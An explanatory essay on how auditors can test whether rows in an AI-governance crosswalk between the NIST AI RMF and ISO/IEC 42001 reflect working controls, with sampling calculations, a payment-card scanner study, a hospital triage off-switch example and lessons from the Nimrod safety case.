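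Auditors must at least use interviews, observation and records, and they may also test the AI system. None of the clauses that NABCB lists requires them to test it or to count how many people it harms. A certifier may grant a certificate while minor nonconformities remain if it has accepted the company's plan for correcting them.

Before the audit, the certifier asks the company whether it will withhold any confidential information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it can't audit the system adequately without that information, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. Otherwise the audit can go ahead, and the company may receive a certificate although the auditors never saw the data behind its model. The clause on certificates doesn't require any mention of what the company withheld, though it does require the version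 of the Statement of Applicability and a statement that the company may not use the certificate to label products, processes or services.

Outside assessors have stronger powers under the AI Act. Naderi and colleagues explain that a notified body examining a high-risk system's technical documentation may ask the provider for more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to carry out adequate tests itself. BSI, where Naderi and colleagues work, sells tests of a model's fairness and robustness as a separate service that can complement ISO/IEC 42001 certification. ISO's final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 also allows for an AI product certification scheme that uses the company's management certificate as part of the evidence. The management certificate alone doesn't show whether anyone tested a particular system, so a buyer who wants assurance about that system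 has to ask.

### Seven tests, roughly in order of cost

To check whether a crosswalk row describes a working control, an auditor can go further than the certification rules require. The table lists seven tests. The easiest need only the two texts, and the hardest need a way to count harm.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What a failure reveals | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the clause into single obligations | Both texts | A requirement that nothing in the row covers | That anyone does the work |
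| Have a second mapper fill the row blind | Both texts and another expert | A match that depends on one person's judgement, or on a slip | That the reading they share is correct |
| Trace the row to dated evidence from the live system | Records, logs and version numbers | A control that staff skipped or ran on a different version | That the method measures the right thing |
| Ask what decision a bad result changed | Failed results and what followed them | A test that nobody acts on | That the response reduced harm |
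| Plant a known fault | A copy of the system and its controls | A kind of fault that the control misses | That the control would catch other faults |
| Compare harm with and without the control | Comparable cases and a count of harm | A control with little effect, if there are enough cases | That the effect will last, or hold for other users |
| Check incidents against rows marked as covered | Complaints, incident reports and outside sources | Harm that the row was supposed to prevent | That no harm went unreported |

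Checking in this order saves money because an auditor can stop at the first failure. If half of a row's obligations have no match, the auditor can tell that the row is incomplete without running an experiment.

### Checking the row against the texts

Measure 2.6, the NIST outcome on safety, shows what splitting a clause involves. In the crosswalk that NIST hosts, its text contains at least eight obligations:

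- regular evaluation for the safety risks that the company has identified;
- a demonstration that the system is safe before deployment;
- remaining risk within the company's tolerance;
- an ability to fail safely, especially outside the limits of what the system knows;
- safety metrics that reflect reliability;
- safety metrics that reflect robustness;
- safety metrics that reflect real-time monitoring;
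- safety metrics that reflect how quickly people respond to failures.

An auditor can now check which of the row's four ISO entries meets each item on the list. Risk assessment helps with the first and third, and verification and validation with several others. None of the four titles mentions failing safely or response times, so the auditor has to find evidence for those elsewhere or mark them as gaps. This takes perhaps half an hour, and the company only has to supply its crosswalk.

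In the blind test, a second expert maps the clauses without seeing the original matches and may leave rows blank. At ten minutes a row, all 72 NIST outcomes would take 12 hours. The auditor then looks at the rows where the two mappings differ. The second expert would probably add verification and validation to the security row, where Microsoft left it out. The comparison would also reveal copying errors, because someone working from the ISO text would have no reason to write "customers" beside the number of the AI policy. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two experts with the same training can misread a clause in the same way. A language model wouldn't be a blind mapper if its training data included the published table.

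### Tracing the row to the live system

The auditor next moves from the texts to the records, and it helps to trace these in both directions. Starting from the file, the auditor takes a bias test that the lender ran in March, notes the model's version number and checks whether that version ever scored real applicants. The auditor also traces back from the live system, because only that route can uncover a version that nobody tested. This means picking a refusal from last Tuesday, finding out which version made it and asking for that version's bias test.

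The auditor can also check when the tests were run. Companies usually know when certification auditors are coming, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the two sides to agree on the dates in advance, although short-notice visits are possible, for example after a complaint. If all of the lender's test results come from the month before the audit, the auditor learns how the lender prepares for audits but very little about the rest of the year.

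A model can also change between visits. Certified companies have to report changes that may affect their management system. The standard's examples include new owners, key staff and sites, but not new model versions, so the auditor should ask for a list of every version since the last visit.

Tracing takes time, so auditors usually check a sample. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for "appropriate sampling" without specifying a sample size, and requires the report to include a disclaimer that the audit is based on a sample. An auditor can be more precise about how much doubt a sample leaves.

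Suppose a crosswalk has 72 rows, the auditor draws 20 at random, and all 20 have proper evidence. How many of the other 52 could be unsupported? If the crosswalk contains K unsupported rows, the sample looks clean only if all K happen to be among the 52 that the auditor didn't check. The chance that the first unsupported row is among them is 52/72. Given that, the chance for the next is 51/71, and so on for K factors. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

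P(clean sample) = C(72 − K, 20) / C(72, 20) = 52/72 × 51/71 × 50/70 × … (K factors)

| Unsupported rows in the crosswalk | Chance that a sample of 20 finds none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 8 | 6.3% |
| 9 | 4.3% |

If nine rows were unsupported, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out nine or more at 95% confidence, but not eight, which is 11% of the crosswalk. Ruling out four or more would require a clean sample of 38 rows, and ruling out even one would require a clean sample of 69 of the 72.

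The calculation works only if the auditor draws the rows at random and recognises any unsupported row among them. A company that offers 20 rows of its own choosing has shown nothing about the other 52. ISO/IEC 42006 points towards a "risk-based selection" of evidence, in which auditors concentrate on what could do the most damage. That is sensible, but it leaves the auditor knowing less about the other rows. Suppose the auditor uses 12 of the 20 checks on the 12 most dangerous rows and draws the other eight at random from the remaining 60. If all 20 pass, the auditor knows that the dangerous rows have evidence, but can't rule out 17 unsupported rows among the other 60. I would still choose this split for a medical system, where one missing control can kill somebody, and the plain random sample for a company whose honesty is in doubt.

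### Asking what a bad result changed

An auditor can ask for every bad test result from the past year and trace each one to a decision, such as a delayed release, a retrained model or a signed explanation of why the lender went ahead anyway. Complete test records alone don't show that anyone reads them. If the same people approved every release on schedule whatever the results were, the test isn't working as a control.

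Sometimes the records contain no bad results to follow. The models may all have been good, or the threshold may be so lenient that nothing can fail. The auditor can't tell which from the records, but can create a bad result on purpose to find out.

### Planting a known fault

Online shops that take cards, for example, must pass a quarterly security scan, and for most of them the scan is the only outside check. On-site audits are for shops with more than a million transactions a year. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a shop with 35 known security flaws to find out how reliable a pass was.

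The shop ran on real e-commerce software, with accounts, a shopping cart and a dummy payment service. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, but not the other six, which concerned stored data, such as card security codes kept in the database. The industry's rules require shops to fix 26 of the 29. The researchers ordered scans from six commercial services. After each scan, they fixed only what that service demanded, then ordered another, until the service certified the shop.

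All six certified it with flaws remaining.

| Scanner | Approved by the industry's security council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same engine) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

Even the best scanner left seven flaws that the rules require shops to fix. None of the six scanners detected that the shop sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection or found either of the two login forms through which an attacker could send commands to the database.

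Each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, and the traffic showed that they had tested for the kinds of flaw they failed to find. An auditor who asked only for dated evidence that the scan had run would have accepted these scans.

Some scanners also failed the question about decisions. All six detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, an automatic failure under the industry's guidelines. Four reported it and certified the shop anyway.

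Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 live websites that accept cards, using 17 tests that wouldn't disturb a working shop. They found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification on 86% of the sites. The researchers assumed that the sites had passed their scans, because banks require it, but didn't confirm this for each site. Much of the total comes from the 63% of sites that loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. More alarming flaws were rarer, such as failing to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection (14%) or leaving the database port open to the internet (5%). The test shop is the stronger evidence because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with it.

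Planted faults suit the lender's problem because in an invented data set the auditor decides who would repay. The auditor could create 10,000 applicants and a model that refuses 45% of creditworthy applicants in group B and 20% in group A, then submit the model to the lender's release process. The model could pass a bias test based on approval rates, with a ratio of 0.90. The auditor would then know within a day that the control misses this kind of discrimination, without access to any customer's file.

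The auditor should also run the control on some sound models, because a bias test that fails every model would catch all the planted faults and still be useless. The best of the card scanners raised a false alarm about the shop's currency menu, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate.

A control that catches ten out of ten planted faults could still miss one in four faults of that kind, because its true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). The result is also little evidence about faults that the auditor didn't think of. And if an AI auditor plants the same faults every year, people can learn which faults to expect. The card industry's council, which tests scanners on sites with planted flaws before approving them, told Rahaman and colleagues that preventing vendors from gaming those tests is a priority.

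### Comparing harm with and without the control

A control can catch every planted fault and still make little difference, perhaps because the fault is rare in practice or another control would have caught it. The auditor has to compare outcomes with and without the control to find out whether it makes a difference.

Suppose the lender also has a chatbot, with a filter meant to stop harmful financial advice. Reviewers find 40 harmful answers among 1,000 produced with the filter off, and 36 among another 1,000 produced with it on. A compliance officer might report that the filter reduces harm by 10%.

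The reduction is 4.0% − 3.6% = 0.4 percentage points. Both rates would vary somewhat if the reviewers read another thousand answers, and the standard error measures how much the difference between them would vary:

SE = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.036 × 0.964 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points

95% interval = 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.86 ≈ −1.3 to 2.1 percentage points

The interval includes zero, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the filter works. The data are compatible with anything from a filter that halves the number of harmful answers to one that increases it by about a third, and the officer's 10% is a guess from the middle of that range.

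More data would help, but detecting a small effect takes a lot of it. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 4.0% to 3.6%, reviewers would have to read about 36,000 answers with the filter on and another 36,000 with it off. A drop from 4% to 1% would be obvious with far fewer answers. The auditor can also reduce random variation by sending the chatbot the same questions with the filter on and off.

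Who is in each group matters as much as the numbers. If the lender compares this year's chatbot with last year's, the difference may come from a new model or from customers asking different questions, rather than from the filter. Random assignment avoids this problem, as it did in the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Even then, the result applies only to the current customers and model, and someone who wants to get around the filter may later find a way.

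### Checking incidents against covered rows

The last test starts from harm that has already occurred. The auditor collects complaints and incident reports, works out which control in the crosswalk should have prevented each harm, and checks how the company had marked that control's row.

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant in group B, and she complains that she has repaid several similar loans from another bank, which proves true. The lender had marked the row on bias as covered. The auditor has to find out whether staff skipped the bias test on that version of the model, ignored its result or relied on a test that a biased model could pass.

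One incident doesn't prove that a control fails. A filter that blocks 95 out of 100 harmful answers still lets five through, and complaints will come from those five. The auditor needs to know how many harmful answers the filter blocked, or how the rate of complaints changed after the company introduced it. A run of similar incidents under one row that the crosswalk marks as covered is stronger evidence of failure.

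Certification auditors should be able to do some of this, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit team to be collectively competent in tracing signs of incidents that seriously harm people back to the relevant parts of the management system. Surveillance audits also have to look at how the company handles complaints. But an auditor who relies on the company's own log will miss whatever the company didn't record, so it's worth searching court cases, regulators' decisions and news reports as well. Even that may turn up very little about a lender, because most people whom a model wrongly refuses never find out that the refusal was wrong.

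### What the tests cost

Companies can fairly object that certification auditors don't have time for all this. ISO/IEC 42006 ties the length of an audit largely to how many people work on AI and the company's role, according to *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page by the audit firm Sensiba.

| People working on AI | AI user | AI developer or provider | AI producer | Several roles |
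|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 46–65 | 7 days | 7 days | 10 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 9 days | 9 days | 13 days | 17.5 days |

For a small company that only uses AI, 3.5 days is 28 working hours, or about 44 minutes for each of the 38 controls in Annex A. The auditor also spends some of that time on the main clauses, meetings and the report. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, another certifier, describes a visit that usually takes two days and begins with an opening meeting and a review with top management. Headcount is also a poor guide to how much harm a company can do, since eight people can run a model that scores a million loan applicants.

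But the quick tests fit into the time available, and planting a fault doesn't have to be expensive. Rahaman and colleagues paid $1,198 in scanning fees, partly because two services offered free trials. Their own labour must have cost far more, but they published their shop, so other testers can reuse it. Auditors of AI systems could share planted faults in the same way, as long as they keep some back so that vendors can't prepare for them. The comparison of harm is the only test that will often be too expensive, so an auditor can reserve it for the few rows where a failure would hurt people badly.

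### Confidentiality and the access auditors need

Companies have good reasons to protect their models and data, since customer files contain private information and a competitor could profit from a leaked model. Several of the tests still work with limited access. To plant a fault in the lender's release process, the auditor needs to submit a model and see the verdict, but doesn't need the source code. For other tests, the auditor can choose the inputs and watch the company's staff run them on the company's computers.

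The auditor then has to be sure that the staff are running the real system. The auditor can compare the cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code calculated from the model file, with that of the model in use. A match shows that the files are identical, but the live system may still have different settings or filters around it. If the public can use the system, the auditor can also send it some of the test inputs from an ordinary account and compare the answers.

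Auditors cannot check some requirements without access to the underlying material. For example, nobody can examine training data for bias, as Article 10 of the AI Act requires, without seeing the data or trusting someone who has. ISO/IEC 42006 lets the certifier make one overall judgement about whether the audit is adequate without the withheld material. Deciding row by row would be safer, because withheld training data matter a great deal for the row on bias but hardly at all for the row on staff training.

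Contracts can also keep test results from buyers. Rahaman and colleagues had to leave the scanners anonymous because some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results. A shop owner who reads the study learns that certificates are unreliable, but not which scanner to avoid. Before signing, companies that buy AI systems could ask for the right to test them and share the results.

### Harms too rare to appear in a sample

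Some of the worst harms are so rare that no reasonable sample will include one. If an auditor reviews 1,000 decisions and finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. For a system that makes a million decisions a year, that would mean about 3,000 people seriously harmed. To lower that limit to 1 in 100,000, the auditor would have to review about 300,000 decisions and find no serious harm.

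When a harm is rare, auditors usually measure a more common event that precedes it. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients can count how often a nurse has to move an urgent case up the queue, without waiting for a patient to die. Planting faults also helps, because an auditor can present a rare emergency a hundred times in an afternoon.

A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm, and the lender's approval ratio did not. The hospital should check whether more patients come to harm on shifts with more corrections. Nobody can make that check when the harm has never occurred, as with some of the dangers people fear from advanced AI, so the choice of proxy then rests on argument alone.

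### The danger of switching a control off

Comparing harm with and without a control requires some people to go without it. That may be acceptable for a filter that corrects the tone of a chatbot's answers, but an ethics committee would be right to refuse if the filter stops the chatbot from encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves.

A test environment avoids the danger. The company copies the system, removes the control from the copy and runs recorded questions through it. Reviewers then count the harmful answers, which no customer sees. But recorded questions don't change in response to the system, as a real user's would. A person who gets a bad answer may ask something worse next, and an attacker who meets a filter will rephrase the request. Reviewers also have to judge whether an answer would have hurt someone, since they can't observe actual harm.

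A company can introduce a new control at randomly chosen branches a month before the others and compare the two groups. Nobody loses protection they already had, though the later branches do wait for it. This works best if the company plans it before launch, because once every branch has the control, getting a comparison means removing it from some of them. If the company considers an existing control too important to remove, it can compare the normal version with a stricter one. That comparison can show whether the stricter version does more good, but not whether the existing version does any.

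## What should a crosswalk record so that its gaps show?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency, and its compliance officer wants to know whether staff can switch it off if it starts making bad decisions. The relevant row in the crosswalk that NIST hosts is Manage 2.4. The officer wouldn't find the answer in its four ISO/IEC 42001 entries, which are mostly about documents. A few more fields in that row could show what is missing.

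### Rebuilding the row for Manage 2.4

The mapper first has to split Manage 2.4 into single obligations. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system. Because of the "or", any one of the three is enough in the split below. Another mapper might require all three, so the row should record which reading the mapper chose. The hospital's details are invented, and "added" marks ISO entries missing from Microsoft's row.

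| Obligation | Related ISO entries | What the hospital has | Met in full? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to replace, disengage or deactivate the system exists | Technical documentation; information for users; design and development processes | An off switch, and paper forms to replace the system | Yes |
| Staff can put it into practice | None | Two successful drills, both on weekday afternoons | No, nobody has tried it at night |
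| Someone is responsible for doing so | Roles and responsibilities (added) | A named person on every day rota | No, the night rota has no name |
| That person understands the responsibility | Competence (added) | Correct answers from all eight day-shift leaders | No, nobody has asked the night staff |
| Staff can tell when the system departs from its intended use | Intended use; operation and monitoring (added) | An alert when nurses overrule more than 5% of its decisions in a shift | Yes |

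The hospital fully meets two of the five obligations, or 40%, although the original row would count as covered.

NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook of voluntary suggestions, lists further steps, including setting thresholds for switching a system off, planning a backup, keeping records for investigators, finding the root cause and deciding what the system must achieve before it returns to service. Counting these steps as obligations would distort the percentage. The mapper should still note them separately, because a hospital that switched off its triage system with no paper forms ready would satisfy the wording of Manage 2.4 but leave its patients untriaged.

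The next table compares Microsoft's row with a rebuilt one.

| Field | Microsoft's row | Rebuilt row |
|---|---|---|
| Relation and direction | Missing | The ISO entries support Manage 2.4 in part; meeting them all does not meet it |
| Obligations not fully met | Missing | Three of five, all because of night shifts |
| System | Missing | Triage system, version 4.2, main emergency department |
| Method and test conditions | Missing | Drill to switch to paper triage within 10 minutes; weekday afternoons, normal staffing |
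| Grade of evidence | Missing | Tested on the live system by day; nothing by night; no evidence of effect |
| Versions of the texts | Final draft of ISO/IEC 42001; no version for the NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001:2023; NIST framework 1.0 |
| Mapper and reviewer | Missing from the table, though NIST's website names Microsoft | The hospital's compliance officer; an emergency nurse from another hospital |
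| Expiry date | Missing | 30 June 2027, or sooner if either text or the software changes |
| Finding that would cancel the match | Missing | A shift on which nobody present can switch to paper within 10 minutes |

Microsoft could have filled in the fields for the relation, the obligations that the ISO entries leave out, the versions, the names and the expiry date, but only the hospital can supply the system, the test and the evidence. A published crosswalk could include empty columns for those three. If the columns were still blank, anyone who received the table would see that nobody had tested anything.

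The hospital should choose the cancelling finding before it runs a drill. Otherwise a manager whose staff took 25 minutes could argue that 25 minutes was fast enough. Writing the finding down also makes the next step clear: to hold a drill at night.

### What existing formats record

NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of machine-readable file formats for security documents, including one for mappings. Under NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index*, every entry must include one of six relations, such as "subset of", and the mapper can add a rationale, a confidence score and remarks. NIST recommends pairing individual statements from the controls where possible, which is closer to matching single obligations.

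The format also has optional lists of the controls on each side that have no match. These lists matter because a missing entry could otherwise mean that the mapper either found no match or never looked for one, and NIST warns users not to draw conclusions from what a mapping leaves out. Crosswalker's *Registry*, a small project's catalogue of mapping formats, describes another format, SSSOM, which can record that two items do not match. A mapper could use it to note that technical documentation does not provide an off switch, so that nobody later adds the match by mistake.

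Even a precise relation such as "subset" can mislead, because it depends on what is being compared. In an example from NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, one control requires TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, and another requires TLS version 1.2 or above. When NIST compares their wording, the first control is a subset of the second, which adds a condition. When it compares the results of carrying them out, the first is a superset of the second, because four versions of TLS satisfy the first and only two satisfy the second.

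A company running TLS 1.0 does not meet the second control, but a reader who knows that meeting a superset normally means meeting everything inside it would conclude that any company with TLS does. The label means something different here because the sets contain permitted ways of complying instead of obligations, and a control that permits more is weaker. The same NIST page recommends using accurate mappings to infer assessment results from one standard to another, so software could repeat this mistake across thousands of entries. The simplest protection is a yes-or-no field for whether meeting the first text guarantees meeting the second.

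OSCAL's coverage field is even weaker. It holds a number from 0 to 1, and the only method NIST defines for producing that number is "arbitrary", an estimate with no strict formula. The hospital could enter 0.8 for Manage 2.4 without breaking any rule of the format. OSCAL Foundation (2025) slides list demonstrating coverage as one reason to create mappings, so some customers will probably see such numbers.

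Policy Cards, the rule files for AI agents that Mavračić proposes, have nearly the opposite strengths. A card must describe the application, the people involved and the jurisdictions, and it can specify what evidence each rule requires. Exceptions need a named approver and a time limit. But a card refers to a clause of the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 with a short token, which doesn't show how much of the clause the card satisfies. A card for the triage system could include a token for Manage 2.4 even if it contained nothing about the night shift.

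Saxton (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, discloses more than most mappers about how he made his table, which compares the standard with his own AI Adoption Controls Framework. He judges that his controls meet 48 of the table's 65 items directly and the other 17 in part. He says he drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it himself the next day. He states this once for the whole table, but he rates his confidence in each row and often explains the rating.

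The explanations are the best part. For the clause on understanding an organisation's context, Saxton rates his confidence as high and notes that none of his controls requires an explicit context analysis. "High" here means he is confident that the match is partial, but a reader who saw only the rating could easily take it for a strong match.

His review has limits, though. For the clause on treating risks, he lists one control as a direct match with high confidence because it requires a company to record which controls it applies and why. He writes that this record serves as the Statement of Applicability. But that statement must also justify any controls the company leaves out, which his note doesn't mention. Another reviewer might have caught this, or found that the second control in the row fills the gap.

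| Field | OSCAL mapping | Policy Card | Saxton's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | One of six types | None | Direct or partial |
| Unmet parts | Optional lists and remarks | None | Notes on some rows |
| System concerned | None | Required | None |
| Test or evidence | No dedicated field | Evidence fields and thresholds | None |
| Mapper and reviewer | Optional, for the mapping as a whole | Owner of the card | Stated once for the table |
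| Expiry date | None | Available | None |
| Cancelling finding | None | A critical threshold that triggers an audit or escalation | None |

An OSCAL mapping compares texts, and its omissions are reasonable because OSCAL keeps information about systems in other documents, such as a system security plan. The hospital could combine an OSCAL mapping with a Policy Card to get most of the rebuilt row. It would still have to decide what finding cancels a match, because a card's threshold applies to the system's behaviour, not to the comparison of two clauses.

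### Starting from a claim about the system

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some important property, such as being safe enough to use. It supports a top claim by breaking it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. A good case also includes reasons each claim might be false, which specialists call defeaters. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case, and Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe industries, including petrochemicals, in which operators have to submit one to a regulator.

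The hospital's top claim might be that staff on any shift will take the triage system out of service within 30 minutes if it starts making dangerous errors. The hospital would argue that this will happen if the following four claims are all true.

| Claim | Evidence | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will notice the errors | The alert that counts how often nurses overrule the system | Exhausted nurses may accept whatever it recommends, so the alert never sounds |
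| Someone on duty has the authority to act | Names on the day rota | The night rota has no name |
| The off switch works | Two drills | Other hospital software may keep using the last scores it received |
| Staff can manage with paper forms | A drill with 12 patients waiting | There might be 50 on a winter night |

The first line shows a problem with an obligation that the rebuilt row marked as met. The hospital has an alert, but the alert depends on nurses noticing errors and could fail on the shifts when patients most need it. The hospital could test this by planting errors in a simulated busy shift and counting how many the nurses correct.

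The argument also shows how the claims depend on one another. If each held on 90% of occasions, independently of the rest, all four would hold together on only about 66% of occasions (0.9⁴). A crosswalk that listed the claims in four rows, each marked 90%, would look reassuring because it would leave out this combined figure.

A mapper starts with a clause and looks for a match, while someone building an assurance case starts with a harm and asks what would have to be true to prevent it. Manage 2.4 doesn't mention whether staff could handle 50 patients using paper, so a mapper has no reason to ask. However, an assurance case takes more work and can be persuasive but wrong.

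### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

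The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had plenty of time and money. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* cites the Haddon-Cave review's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the work of showing it was safe as paperwork.

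Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many of the Ministry of Defence's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists among them excessive length, obscure language, a failure to focus on major hazards, and routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have examined the type of aircraft. In a 2013 speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, he said outsourcing the Nimrod's safety case had produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe".

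The rebuilt row could fail in the same way. A consultant could fill in every field from the hospital's manuals, name a colleague as reviewer and choose a cancelling finding that could never occur. The extra fields would then make the row more convincing but no more accurate. The hospital can reduce this risk by preferring entries that an outsider can check in person, for example by asking emergency department staff at 3 a.m. who is allowed to switch the system off.

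Haddon-Cave did not conclude that organisations should abandon safety cases. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on attitude. Attitude is hard to audit, so independent checks seem a safer basis for trust. The ministry's equipment agency, Defence Equipment & Support, says his review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator for defence aviation.

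The Nimrod is a single case, and the review criticized how people had carried out the work. But Sujan and colleagues also cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. The hospital therefore has good reasons to write an assurance case for its triage system, but no proof that doing so will keep patients safer than a careful crosswalk would.

### Which rows are worth the work

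If a plain match takes ten minutes and a rebuilt row takes three hours, rebuilding all 72 rows of the NIST crosswalk would take 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. Rebuilding only the 12 rows where a failure could injure patients, and leaving the other 60 plain, would take the hospital 46 hours. Readers are also less likely to overlook a major hazard among minor ones in a shorter document.

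A full safety case can cost far more. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for the Nimrod's second safety case at over £3 million, which no hospital should spend on a chatbot that answers questions about parking.

Good reviewers are also scarce, since few people know both AI standards and emergency medicine. The hospital can have one reviewer compare the texts and a nurse from elsewhere check what happens on the ward. A language model can draft the text comparison, as in Saxton's table, but staff still have to run the drill.

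Some companies will be reluctant to write down what they haven't done. If a patient came to harm at night, a lawyer might obtain the crosswalk row showing that the hospital knew nobody was assigned to the night rota. The hospital could limit this risk by sharing the full row only with auditors and regulators, but assigning someone to the rota would protect it better.

Vendors have a different reason to keep crosswalks simple, which is that a percentage is easy to advertise. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a page comparing two NIST security catalogues, shows visitors a coverage figure of 27% for free, but they have to pay for the list of 268 gaps. Buyers could change this incentive by asking vendors for the unmet obligations before the score.

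A plain crosswalk is enough if people use it only to find related passages and the mapper states that purpose. Two sentences at the top would do: "This table helps readers of the NIST framework find related passages in ISO/IEC 42001. A match does not mean that an organization that meets one passage also meets the other."

Microsoft's table doesn't repeat the caution on NIST's list of crosswalks, so anyone who downloads the table alone will miss it. A caution like this needs to be in the file itself. If a company later sends that file to a customer as evidence of safety, it is using the table for a new purpose, so the rows the customer relies on need the other fields too.
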